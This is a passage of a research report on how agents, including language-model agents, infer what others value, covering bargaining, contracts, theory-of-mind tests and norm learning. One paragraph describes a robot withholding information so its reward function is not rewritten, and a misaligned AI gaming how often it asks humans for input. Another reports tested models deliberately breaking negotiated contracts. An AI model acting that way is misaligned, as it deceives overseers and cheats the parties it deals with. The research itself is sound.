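Bargaining gives both sides a reason to misstate what they value. Suppose the farmer might sell the tractor owner a strip of land worth 40 to her and 60 to him. Each knows only their own figure. They agree to write down their values and to trade at the midpoint if his is at least as high as hers.

If both are honest, the price is 50 and each gains 10. If she writes 55 and he is honest, the price is 57.5 and she gains 17.5. If he writes 45 and she is honest, the price is 42.5 and he gains 17.5. If she writes 55 and he writes 45, his figure is below hers, so there is no sale and they lose the joint gain of 20.

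Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson (1983) calculated how far a buyer and a seller would each misstate their value if both values could lie anywhere from 0 to 100 with equal probability. In their equilibrium, the seller asks for two-thirds of her value plus 25, and the buyer offers two-thirds of his plus about 8. The farmer would ask for about 52 and the tractor owner would offer about 48, so they would keep missing a sale that suits both. The two trade only if the land is worth at least 25 more to the buyer than to the seller. That happens 28 per cent of the time, although a sale would be worthwhile 50 per cent of the time. The missed sales are the least valuable ones, so they still obtain 84 per cent of the possible gains.

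Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no other procedure achieves more in this example without outside money. Their theorem covers any buyer and seller whose private values are independent and drawn from overlapping continuous ranges. If both sides must expect to gain by taking part and nobody else contributes money, no procedure can produce a sale exactly when the buyer values the thing more, however many rounds of talk it includes.

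Outside money would help because it can make the price each party faces independent of what that party says. If the tractor owner pays the value the farmer wrote down, and she receives the value he wrote down, neither can improve their own price by lying. But he would then pay 40 and she would receive 60, so somebody else would have to supply the other 20.

The theorem doesn't apply if the ranges don't overlap. If everyone knew that the land was worth at most 45 to her and at least 55 to him, they could trade at 50 without telling each other anything.

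### Signals, true and false

An agent can make its claims more believable by doing something that would be harder to do if they were false. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the economist Michael Spence's model of education, in which employers offer a higher wage to applicants with more schooling. Able applicants find school easier, so they get the education and the others don't, even if the schooling teaches nothing useful.

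The milk buyer could send a signal of this kind by spending a day at a council meeting to oppose the fence. Suppose he values the day at 6 and going would certainly save the path. He will go if the path is worth 10 to him and stay at home if it is worth 4. If he goes, the farmer can infer that the path is worth more than 6 to him, but not how much more, and he has to give up a day to show her that.

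Actions can also mislead. Most methods for inferring values from behaviour assume that the agent isn't trying to influence the observer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider a robot that predicts that a human may rewrite its reward function, and so withholds information to keep the one it has. They also ask whether an advanced AI system's willingness to seek input from humans could show that its goals match theirs. A badly aligned system would have more to lose from being overruled, so it might ask less often. But if it knew that people were counting its requests, it could ask about matters on which it already agreed with them and act alone on the rest. This is speculation about future systems, but people can mislead one another in the same way. A neighbour could ask the farmer's opinion on hedges all year and still sell the shared well without consulting him.

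### Publishing the function itself

If the agents were programs, they could try to avoid these problems by publishing their utility functions. A genuine utility function would show how an agent ranks every outcome it covers, including ones nobody had thought to ask about. It wouldn't show what the agent believes or how it makes decisions, and replication requires both. For example, a buyer who wrongly believes that the farmer is about to double her prices may leave even though he likes her milk best. Anyone reading the function would also have to trust that the agent acts on it.

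Source code could settle that last question, if the reader could confirm that the program was running that code and that its owner wouldn't later replace it. She could run the program on a description of her fence and see how it reacted, without working out what it valued. But she would need to give it the same information the real agent has, some of which may be private. If the program also tried to run hers, both runs might go on forever. Even if she knew everything the program would do, its behaviour would fit different combinations of goals and ways of pursuing them, as Armstrong and Mindermann found.

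Edelman and colleagues note that disclosing a utility function suits only narrow agents that have one, and disclosing source code suits only software. They suggest that AI agents based on language models could instead make commitments in terms of values. An agent's values indicate which outcomes it cares about and which norms it will follow in many situations. For example, the farmer might commit to keeping her neighbours' routes open so that they can reach one another. This commitment would apply to ploughing and locked gates as well as fences, and the buyer could use it to work out what kind of alternative might satisfy them both.

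Such commitments take more care to express than slogans do. Edelman and colleagues describe work by Klingefjord and colleagues, who used a language model to interview people about how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some wanted it to tell her not to have one, as the Bible says. When asked what they would pay attention to in choosing a response, they named things like a chance for her to consult trusted mentors, which is a more useful guide to new cases. But these people probably had little to gain by lying, whereas a negotiator may have a lot. The proposal from Edelman and colleagues does more to help agents express their values than to help others trust what they say, because it leaves open how to stop agents from falsely claiming principles. They also haven't tested it.

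### Testing contracts between AI agents

Agents can also agree on what each will do without explaining their values. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models negotiate such agreements and whether they keep them.

In their model, two parties with private information first negotiate a contract, then carry it out over several weeks in which chance events can intervene. The contract limits what the two may jointly do, and they comply if their policies meet its terms with a probability of at least 95 per cent. A "rational conditional complier" chooses the most profitable way to comply, but stops cooperating once it sees the other side break the contract. A contract's value to each party is the payoff that party can expect if both behave this way.

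In the main task, a customer orders pizza, pasta and soup from a caterer. Six payments alternate with five deliveries. The customer has $200 and places a private value on each dish, such as $12 for a pizza. Only the caterer knows how likely ingredients are to rise in price, arrive short or spoil. The parties can exchange proposals in English for up to 50 rounds but can't communicate after signing. Sajja and colleagues used six versions of the task, which differed in how much depended on chance, how highly the customer valued the dishes and how much money the caterer had.

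The researchers tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol in every pairing, and 159 of 162 negotiations ended in agreement. However, about 15 per cent of the contracts left at least one side worse off than no deal, and only 77 per cent met the 95 per cent standard for reliability. The models did well when nothing depended on chance, but in the hardest version only three of the nine pairings reached contracts that benefited both sides on average. None of the contracts provided for shortfalls, for instance by allowing a smaller payment after a short delivery. When told to consider such clauses, the models added some, but the contracts became hardly more reliable.

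A simple program often did better than the models while disclosing nothing about its values. It began with an ambitious target, lowered it as the deadline approached, and accepted any offer that met it. The comparison favours the program somewhat, because Sajja and colleagues compared the best of its contracts across a range of settings with the models' averages. Still, the program found contracts that benefited both sides even in the hardest version, so private values alone don't explain the models' failures.

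To test whether the models kept their agreements, the researchers gave 180 ready-made contracts to new copies of the models. The table shows the results against a conditional complier. A party "breaks first" if it violates the contract while the other side is still keeping it. The customer's payoff is its remaining money plus the value of the dishes, and the caterer's is its profit.

| Agent | Breaks first as customer | Customer's payoff | Breaks first as caterer | Caterer's payoff |
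|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 347.1 | 41.7% | 53.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 355.8 | 16.1% | 40.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 366.1 | 28.9% | 54.7 |
| Conditional complier | 0% | 343.8 | 2.8% | 49.0 |

As the customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically waited for all the food and then withheld the last payment. The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read their reasoning and classified 94 per cent of the customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 56 per cent of the caterers'. Most of the caterers' other breaches came from bad planning. This evidence is preliminary, and the classification excludes 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's breaches as customer because they had no usable reasoning.

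These rates don't show that the models are unusually dishonest, because the researchers had told them to maximise their own payoff, and a customer faced no consequences for withholding the last payment. A perfectly selfish customer would always withhold it, yet Claude Opus 5 broke the contract first in little more than a quarter of its games as customer. When the researchers told the models not to break a contract first, or that they would deal with the same party again, breaches fell to between 3 and 13 per cent, although this often reduced the models' payoffs.

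The wording of the task also mattered. In the hardest version, averaged over both roles and all opponents, Claude Opus 5 broke first in 32 per cent of catering games. When the same game was about AI hosting, with the amounts of money multiplied by 1,000, it broke first in 57 per cent. An agent's record with one kind of contract may therefore be a poor guide to how it will treat another.

### How far a contract replaces knowledge of values

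The customer can judge an offer if she knows her own values and what the caterer promises, even if she doesn't know the price of basil. But the two would have to know much more about each other to find the best possible contract, and the bargaining example shows why they might not reveal it.

After signing, she also needs to know whether the caterer will perform. Sajja and colleagues give a condition for parties who expect to make the same contract again and again, and who stop dealing for good after a breach. Let *R* be a party's payoff from one contract if both sides comply, *T* its payoff if it cheats while the other complies, and *P* its payoff if both cheat. With a discount factor of *δ* from one contract to the next, it will comply as long as

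*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

In one of the test contracts, the customer pays $180, with only $6 due after the last delivery. Suppose she gains 30 from each contract, or 36 if she withholds the $6, and nothing if both cheat. She will pay if *δ* is at least 6/36, or about 0.17. If the last payment were $60 and everything else stayed the same, *δ* would have to be at least 60/90, or about 0.67. A caterer can deal safely with a less patient customer by collecting most of the money early, but this gives the caterer more opportunity to cheat. Under the test contract, after the second payment it has received $130 but made only one of its five deliveries.

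Each side therefore still has to estimate the other's patience and what the other would gain by cheating. This is much less to infer than a whole evaluation function, but a contract can't provide this information.

An agent that will deal with another party only once may still plan to comply if the other party can foresee its plan before signing and the agent can bind itself to that plan. Nobody would knowingly sign with an agent that planned to take the money and deliver nothing. But foresight may not prevent a small breach at the end. A caterer that expects a $20 profit would sign even if it foresaw losing the last $6, and when that loss came, it would have no deliveries left to withhold.

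### What talking does achieve

Talk works best where the speaker gains nothing by lying. If Ann phones Ben to say she is going to the station, he has good reason to believe her, because she wants to meet him. They then don't have to work out what each expects the other to expect. The two farmers with the ditch could also have avoided their quarrel by saying that one cared about the date and the other about the depth. Each might have exaggerated a little to get the other to dig more, but both would have lost more if they had stopped cooperating.

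The farmer can also ask the milk buyer about one plan instead of asking what he values. Her fence is worth 8 a year to her and his custom is worth 20. Suppose a gate would cost her 2 a year, and she offers to install one if he agrees to keep buying her milk for three years. If he signs and keeps his word, she is 6 a year better off. His signing shows her that he prefers the deal to refusing it, which is enough for her decision even if she never finds out why.

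He may hold out for a wider gate that he doesn't need, and they could fail to agree on a deal that would suit them both. If he does sign, the agreement covers only the fence, the gate and the milk, so she will have to ask him again before she buys geese.

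## How well do current AI systems infer what other agents want?

Suppose the farmer has an AI agent negotiate with the milk buyer for her. To do this well, the agent has to work out from the buyer's messages that he cares more about early deliveries than price. It then has to act on this, for example by offering him early deliveries if he accepts the fence. Researchers have tested language model agents on both tasks. They have also tested the more basic skill of answering questions about what the characters in a story believe or want.

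In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. In *Position* (2024), Riemer and colleagues distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict others, from functional theory of mind, the ability to respond rationally to how they behave. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a player who correctly predicts that an opponent will play rock and then plays scissors. Riemer and colleagues found the reverse in a model they trained, which responded to its partners better than it predicted them. Testing one ability is therefore a poor way to measure the other.

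### Stories with a hidden fact

In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested three small open models on SimpleToM, a set of short stories with three questions each. For example, a story might say that a customer is carrying a sealed bottle of sour milk to the till. The questions would be whether she knows the milk is sour, whether she will pay for it or complain, and whether paying for it would be reasonable.

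Each question has two possible answers, so guessing gets half of them right. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, got 99.4 per cent right on what the characters knew, but only 28.9 per cent on what they would do and 26.2 per cent on whether their actions made sense. The last two scores are far worse than guessing, so the model's errors were systematic. It may have answered as if the characters would act on facts that only the reader had. The farmer made a similar mistake when she imagined herself as the milk buyer and kept her own values.

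When the researchers reminded the model of what the character knew, its score for predicting behaviour rose to 63.2 per cent. The model could therefore use a fact about someone's mind much better when the prompt stated it, although 63 per cent is still not far above guessing. Brief extra training on a solved question brought the score to 69.7 per cent. A solved example in the prompt raised it to 66 per cent but lowered the score for judging actions to 14 per cent.

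The other two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-oss-20B, also did better at recognising what characters knew than at applying it. On a different test, OpenToM, the gap was never more than 8.5 points, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the questions. The results show that a model can pass one kind of question and fail the other, but all three models are much smaller than the leading models of 2026, which may not have this weakness.

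Saxena and colleagues also tested the models on Hi-ToM, which has questions about where objects are and where one character thinks another thinks they are. The models scored between 33 and 41 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing among the fifteen possible answers. Llama and Qwen reached about 60 per cent when the prompt included solved examples, and GPT-oss reached 47 per cent with extra training. Small models can therefore follow some nested beliefs, but not reliably.

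### Preferences behind actions

These stories mostly test whether a model can keep track of what people know, but the farmer's agent has to infer what the milk buyer wants. A good way to grade such an inference is to compare it with that of an ideal observer, which uses all the evidence and makes no calculation errors. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) makes this kind of comparison. In its task, an agent walks towards one of several restaurants, some of which may be closed, and the observer has to infer which food the agent prefers.

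Suppose an observer thinks a man is equally likely to prefer noodles or curry. When both restaurants are open, someone who prefers noodles goes to the noodle restaurant 90 per cent of the time, and someone who prefers curry goes there 20 per cent of the time. If the man goes there, an ideal observer raises the probability that he prefers noodles to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82 per cent. If the curry restaurant is closed and he would have gone to the noodle restaurant whichever food he preferred, the probability stays at 50 per cent. Researchers can measure how far a model departs from these probabilities, for example by becoming nearly certain in the first case or changing its estimate in the second.

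The paper compares this ideal with language models working alone and with a hybrid. In the hybrid, the language model proposes preferences the agent might have and estimates how likely each action would be under each one, and an ordinary program calculates the probabilities. Another version gives the language model all the figures and has it do the calculation, which helps to distinguish bad arithmetic from a bad understanding of people. The observer is ideal only if it has the right account of how preferences lead to actions, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it can't get this account from behaviour alone.

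*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) tests a similar hybrid in negotiations among several parties. A language model extracts hints about each party's priorities from that party's statements, and a Bayesian program combines them with the numbers in the party's proposals. This consistently did better than having the language model infer the preferences directly, so direct inference seems to leave some of the evidence unused. But the method assumes that the parties speak sincerely, and negotiators often gain by being insincere.

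*PrefBench* (2026) has language models sell configurable products to simulated buyers. The seller sees a public description of the buyer and their conversation, but not how much the buyer would pay, how patient he is or which features he likes. The models made a deal more than 99 per cent of the time. This shows that they can follow the rules and reach agreement, but a seller can do both by asking for less than the buyer would pay. Suppose the product costs nothing to make, half the buyers would pay 100 and the other half 40, and the seller can make each buyer only one offer. Asking everyone for 40 always makes a sale but earns 40 per buyer, while asking everyone for 100 makes a sale half the time and earns an average of 50. A seller who could tell the two kinds of buyer apart would earn an average of 70.

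### A seller who knows what the buyer wants

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a seller gains anything from knowing a buyer's priorities. A buyer and a seller negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, including the price, model, colour and warranty. Each side had private weights for how much it valued each term. In some negotiations, one or both sides also got a ranked list of the other's priorities. The experiment used Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model, and was repeated with DeepSeek-R1.

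A language model assessed the agents' beliefs by comparing each agent's written reasoning with the other side's five largest weights. By halfway through a negotiation, more than 70 per cent of what informed buyers had written about the seller's priorities was correct. This is weaker evidence of inference than it looks, because the informed agents had a list of the other side's priorities in their prompts. Agents without the list were less accurate but still did better than chance, and they could only have learned about the other side from the conversation.

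The table shows each side's utility from 100 negotiations in each condition with Qwen3-235B-A22B. A utility of 0 is the point at which an agent would walk away, and 1 is its ideal deal.

| Who had the other's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

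When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three standard errors, but the seller's loss is about 1.7, so it could be chance. The information made deals slightly better for the two sides combined, but it didn't help the seller, who could have used it to find out what to charge for.

The sellers in the experiment tended to move towards what they thought the buyer wanted without getting anything in return, although a seller who knows that the buyer badly wants a truck can ask for a higher price in exchange. When the two sides wanted different options for the model, interior, warranty or service, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 per cent of cases. When the seller gave way on the model or interior, the final price was within about $1,000 of the price when the buyer gave way. The price depended much more on the first figure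 mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

The sellers may have given things away because developers train language models to be helpful. But the buyers apparently ran on the same model, and they tended to hold back what they thought the seller wanted. If helpfulness is the cause, the model may show it mainly when serving customers.

Cosentino and colleagues tried to fix the problem by making both agents write down, before each offer, what they would concede and what they would demand in return. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13 to 20 per cent, and the deals were no more efficient. The agents could describe a sensible trade, but their trades didn't fit together over several turns. The experiment covers two open models, so we can't infer from it how the strongest models of late 2026 would bargain.

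### Telling partners what they need to know

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between how well agents answer questions about what others know and how well they act on that knowledge. Two or more agents have to arrange objects in a simulated house, but each can enter only some rooms and send only a few messages, and each has private information. For example, one agent might know which cabinet a bowl belongs on when only another can reach it. The first has to realise that the second doesn't know this and tell it in time. At the end, the researchers ask each agent questions about what the others know.

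They included only tasks that agents could complete when every agent had all the information, so the main difficulty should be working out who knows what and whom to tell. The table gives average results for four of the seven models they tested.

| Model | Standard tasks completed | Standard questions correct | Hard tasks completed | Hard questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
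| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

Juneja and colleagues emphasise that no model completed any hard task in all three of its attempts, although the seven models answered an average of 45 per cent of the questions about those tasks correctly. That result adds little information to the averages, because a model that succeeds 6.7 per cent of the time would complete all three attempts only about once in 3,300 sets of three if its attempts were independent.

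The wide gap between answering and acting on the hard tasks is partly a result of how the researchers made them, using a process designed to produce failures. An AI program wrote new tasks after seeing examples, and leading models had failed 90 per cent of the examples used for the hard set, compared with 80 per cent for the standard set. The questions in the hard set were also probably easier, since most models answered far more of them correctly than they did on the standard tasks. On the standard tasks, both Gemini models acted successfully more often than they answered correctly.

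Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of what the agents knew. In one, an agent named the right cabinet only after its partners had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong one. Other agents kept asking a partner to act in a room that the partner couldn't enter. The tasks varied in how many layers of knowledge they involved, from learning a fact to making sure that one partner knew that another knew it. Agents were unreliable however many layers a task had, so the layering was not the main obstacle.

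In other tests, models have failed even to work out what a partner knows. *ToMAS* (2026) cites earlier work in which models scored above 80 per cent on understanding the environment they shared with a partner, but below 40 per cent on questions that required them to work out what the partner knew.

Developers have released stronger models since Juneja and colleagues published their results in May 2026. The catering study tested some of those models, but it measured how well they negotiated and kept contracts, not how well they inferred what the other side wanted. The household tasks also test knowledge more than values. Half of them give agents private goals, but an agent can fail these tasks without misjudging what anyone wants.

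### Predicting a partner and ignoring the prediction

The gap between predicting and acting also appears in much simpler games. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models play one another in ten-round games with two options per player. The models date from 2023 or earlier.

Players in the prisoner's dilemma face the same choice as the two farmers do in a single year with their ditch, with defecting in place of shirking. GPT-4 scored 87 per cent of its maximum in this family of games. After its partner had defected once, it never cooperated again, however often the partner cooperated. But a player can score well here without understanding its partner, because defecting scores more in a single round whatever the partner does.

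In the battle of the sexes, two players want to meet but prefer different events. In the version GPT-4 played, a player gets 10 points for meeting at its own favourite event and 7 for meeting at the other's. People often take turns in this game, so the researchers paired GPT-4 with a simple program that alternated between the events. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so it matched the program in five of ten rounds and earned 50 points. It would have earned 85 by taking turns.

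GPT-4 could predict the pattern, however. When the researchers asked what the other player would do next, it answered correctly from the fifth round onwards as a player and from the third as an outside observer. When they had it predict the other player's move before making its own, it took turns from the fifth round onwards.

The models in these games could see everyone's payoffs, so they only had to infer how their partner would play. Some later models have done better. *FAIRGAME* (2025) reports that by the end of repeated games of the same kind, Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. This suggests that not all language models share GPT-4's stubbornness, although newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

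### Copies and strangers

Many of these experiments pair a model with a copy of itself. Two copies are an extreme case of the similar minds Heal described. If both get the same instructions, each can predict the other by deciding what it would do itself, apart from any randomness in their answers. If their instructions differ, as they did for the car buyers and sellers, each still has to find out what the other wants.

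A model could therefore do well with copies of itself without being able to predict a stranger. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared how often 16 models cooperated with copies of themselves and with one another. Most cooperated at least as often with copies as they did, on average, with other models. This suggests that tests with copies overestimate how often models cooperate with others, but it doesn't show that the models predicted strangers badly, since a good predictor should also cooperate less with a partner that defects. Some models did respond to their partner's behaviour. Anthropic's leading models always cooperated with a program that always cooperated, and cooperated much less with one that always defected.

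*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) shows how much the partner matters. On some boards in its trading game, neither player can finish without the other's help. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept all its promises to pay for GPT-4.1's moves, while Qwen-3-30B kept 6 per cent of its promises. GPT-4.1 scored zero when it moved first against Qwen without an enforceable contract. Qwen had also defected 94 per cent of the time against copies of itself, so a record of those games would have given GPT-4.1 a useful warning.

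Different models can also coordinate without inferring anything about each other. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) had four models play the battle of the sexes in all twelve ordered pairings of different models. When the models answered without reasoning step by step, eleven of the twelve pairings mostly or always settled on the opera, the first player's favourite. The second player had correct information that football would give it a higher payoff. But the opera was also listed first, so both models may have tended to choose whichever option came first. If so, they might have failed to coordinate if they had seen the options in different orders.

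### People as partners

Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play ten rounds of each game against GPT-4. Some played the ordinary version and others the version that predicted their move before choosing its own. In the battle of the sexes, people who played the predicting version coordinated with it more often and earned 0.74 points more per round. In the prisoner's dilemma, players' scores were about the same with either version.

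An agent can reach a human-looking compromise without reacting to its partner as a person would. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), people and language-model agents chose how much risk to take when foraging, first alone and then with a partner. In both groups, cautious participants became bolder and bold ones became more cautious. The bolder partner moved further among people, while the more cautious partner moved further among agents. People also adjusted to their partner's latest move, but the researchers detected no such response in the agents. The agents might therefore keep giving way to a partner who never gives way in return.

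People may also treat an AI agent differently from a human. In a large online experiment, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that players were less fair, trusting and cooperative, and coordinated less well, when ChatGPT made their partner's decisions. If the farmer's agent predicts the milk buyer's behavior from how he treats the farmer, it may expect more goodwill than he will show to a machine.

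Language models can help predict how large groups of people behave. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models reproduce the overall patterns of human behaviour in economic games, even without descriptions of individual people. This could help the dairy with ten thousand customers. But even if the farmer learned that 70 per cent of people would put up with her fence, she would still need to know whether the milk buyer was one of them.

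## How do shared norms simplify the inference, and where does that fail?

If everyone in the valley follows one rule about fences, the farmer can watch other people to learn how the milk buyer will judge her fences.

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built a learner around this idea. The learner assumes that everyone near it mostly follows the same norms while pursuing their own aims, and it tries to infer those norms.

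### Pooling the evidence

A Markov game models several agents that act at once, jointly change the state of the world, and each have their own reward function. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's norm-augmented Markov game adds norms. A norm is a function that takes everything an agent has done so far and returns 0 if the agent has complied and 1 if it has not. Each agent has beliefs about which norms the whole group follows nearly all the time. It incurs an internal penalty for breaking a norm it believes in, so it maximises its ordinary reward minus the expected penalty for its violations.

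The learner therefore explains other agents' behaviour by rules they all share and desires that may differ. Its evidence for a rule is that people pass up things they want. If *N* is a set of norms and *a* is what the other agents have just done, the learner updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

*P*(*N* | *a*) ∝ *P*(*a* | *N*) × *P*(*N*)

To calculate *P*(*a* | *N*), the learner works out how the other agents would plan if they were certain that *N* was in force. This assumption can be wrong, because the others may also be learning the norms. But it means the learner doesn't have to infer what each of them believes about the norms, so it doesn't need to build nested models of those beliefs.

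Suppose a villager walks past an apple on someone else's land. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's experiments an apple was worth 1, breaking a norm cost 1, and each possible norm started with a probability of 5 per cent. If no norm forbids taking the apple, taking it is worth 1 and leaving it is worth 0. The Boltzmann formula with *β* = 1 then gives a 27 per cent chance that the villager leaves it. If a norm does forbid it, both options are worth 0 and the chance is 50 per cent. So each time someone leaves an apple, the odds that the norm exists rise by a factor of about 1.86. After ten such cases the learner is more than 95 per cent sure, which is the level at which it adopts a norm. (This ignores the effects of each choice on later rewards.)

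If villagers share a rule, a learner can infer it equally well from one villager leaving ten apples or ten villagers leaving one each. The learner would need ten observations of each villager if their rules were private.

### From 3 × 10^20 sets to 68 beliefs

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave their learner a list of 68 possible norms. Any combination of them might be in force, so there are 2^68 (about 3 × 10^20) possible sets, too many for any program to keep a separate probability for each.

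The learner instead uses what statisticians call a mean-field approximation. It treats the norms as independent and updates its belief in each norm *ν* as if no other norm existed:

*P*(*ν* | *a*) ∝ *P*(*a* | *ν*) × *P*(*ν*)

That leaves 68 beliefs to update.

They tested the learner in a simulated orchard beside a river. Apples grow back faster where there are more apples nearby, and more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Each agent has its own patch of land, and its appearance shows whether it is a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". Three experienced agents followed five norms, including a ban on taking apples from another agent's land, a requirement that cleaners clean the river when it was more than 30 per cent dirty, and a requirement that farmers pay cleaners. A newcomer watched them for 300 steps, and the researchers repeated this 13 times.

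In the table, recall is the share of the five real norms that the newcomer had adopted, and precision is the share of its adopted norms that were real.

| Steps | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 |

The newcomer found most of the real norms quickly. Earlier systems that learned norms by trial and error needed millions of steps, but unlike the newcomer, they didn't start with a model of the world and a list of candidate rules.

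But by the end it had adopted about 13 norms, of which only about four were real. When the experienced agents followed just one norm, its precision fell to 0.06, which again implies about nine false norms. These counts are approximate because they come from averages.

### Why the learner found too many norms

Some of the false norms were bans on things that nobody happened to do. For example, the newcomer often concluded that agents must not move when the river was more than 55 per cent dirty. The others had never broken this rule, but only because they cleaned the river so regularly that it didn't get that dirty.

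Other false norms overlapped with real ones. An agent that cleans the river whenever it is more than 30 per cent dirty also cleans it whenever it is more than 40 per cent dirty, so its behaviour fits both rules. Suppose each rule starts with a probability of 5 per cent, and the newcomer repeatedly sees the cleaner at work when the river is half dirty. Either rule is enough to explain this, so a learner that considered them together would end up giving each a probability of about 51 per cent. The mean-field learner updates each rule as if the other didn't exist, so both probabilities climb towards 100 per cent.

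Many of these mistakes are harmless. Anyone who has to clean at 30 per cent also has to clean at 40 per cent, so believing in the extra duty does not change their behaviour. The learner would therefore behave better than its low precision suggests. The ban on moving is more serious, because an agent that believed in it would have a reason not to walk to a dirty river and clean it.

The newcomer also missed a real norm. After 300 steps, its average confidence that farmers were obliged to pay cleaners was only 0.4. A farmer had to run after its cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed. The newcomer took these failures as evidence that there was no such obligation. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a better learner would distinguish a norm that people try and fail to follow from one that doesn't exist. It would have to look at what the farmer was trying to do, and so pay more attention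 to each individual.

### What a shared pattern doesn't show

Edelman and colleagues propose that agents could identify norms by looking for collective behaviour that individual desires don't explain. This is close to what the orchard learner does, and it requires knowing what each agent desires. The orchard learner takes that knowledge for granted, since every agent in the orchard valued an apple at 1. If the apples in the farmer's valley were sour and she thought they were sweet, she would see ten people leave them on the tree and become confident in a ban that didn't exist. Rewards are still ambiguous, although an error about one person's tastes matters less when there are many other people to watch.

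*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that convergence on one behaviour doesn't show that a population of language-model agents has a norm. Researchers also need to make the agents' expectations visible, including what each thinks others will do and what each thinks others believe it should do. The orchard learner's beliefs are only about how often people comply, but the farmer also needs to know what people think she should do. She might correctly learn that nobody in the valley fences a path and still not know whether anyone would object if she did, since fencing may never have been worth the cost of the posts.

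### Rules that serve no purpose

Norms can also arise among agents that start with none. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three novices in the orchard together. Every 15 steps, each novice randomly picked a set of norms to follow, weighted by its current beliefs. When one happened to follow a rule, the others took this as evidence that the rule existed, which made them more likely to follow it themselves. Within 300 steps, all three were confident in some of the same norms, although nobody had announced or enforced any.

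Many of these norms were useless. A rule against moving while facing east seems to have emerged in 6 of the 13 runs, and the rule against moving beside a dirty river in 8. (The published frequencies are 0.46% and 0.61%, but a single run would be almost 8%, so these are probably proportions.) The novices incurred an internal penalty for breaking any norm they believed in, whatever it was for, and this helped bad rules persist. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan expect agents to end up with better norms if they are more strategic about which ones they obey.

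Useless norms may have an indirect benefit. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan cite research by Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield on "silly rules", which can help stabilise a system of norms by giving people information. For example, if everyone in the valley has to wear a hat to market, the farmer can see every week whether her neighbours still care about rules. She would learn much less from a rule against selling other people's cows, because hardly anyone has occasion to break it.

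Useful norms can also die out. In another experiment, six agents had limited lifespans, and a child that knew none of the norms replaced each agent that died. A ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, because a child could learn it from all five of the others. But the group eventually forgot its duties, even when agents lived for 600 steps. Evidence about a norm can be pooled only across the people it applies to, and each duty applied to a role that only two agents had, so a child had one colleague to learn from. The agents also reconsidered which norms to follow every ten steps, so they often abandoned long tasks halfway, which gave the child even less evidence.

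### Learning from punishments

A newcomer can also learn a group's rules from what it punishes, without knowing what anyone wants. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave each agent a classifier, a neural network that takes an observation of another agent and predicts whether the group would punish it. The agents trained their classifiers on a public record of every opportunity one agent had to punish another and whether it did. They also received a bonus for punishing an agent that their classifier predicted the group would punish, and a penalty, usually twice as large, for punishing any other agent.

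One of the test games had sixteen agents who could plant and eat red, green or blue berries. A colour grew faster the more of the field it filled, so everyone gained from settling on a single colour. Half the agents got twice as much reward from red as from other colours, and the other half got twice as much from green. All of them preferred eating to planting. They punished one another with a beam that froze the target for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards took 10 points from the target. Agents took on the colour they had last planted and tended to turn grey after eating, so their recent behaviour was easy to see.

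Over 20 training runs, agents with classifiers concentrated more on one colour and earned more in total than agents without them, even after subtracting the reward they lost when punished. They did not punish less often, so the gain must have come from a change in when they punished. A second game, in which agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, gave similar results over ten runs.

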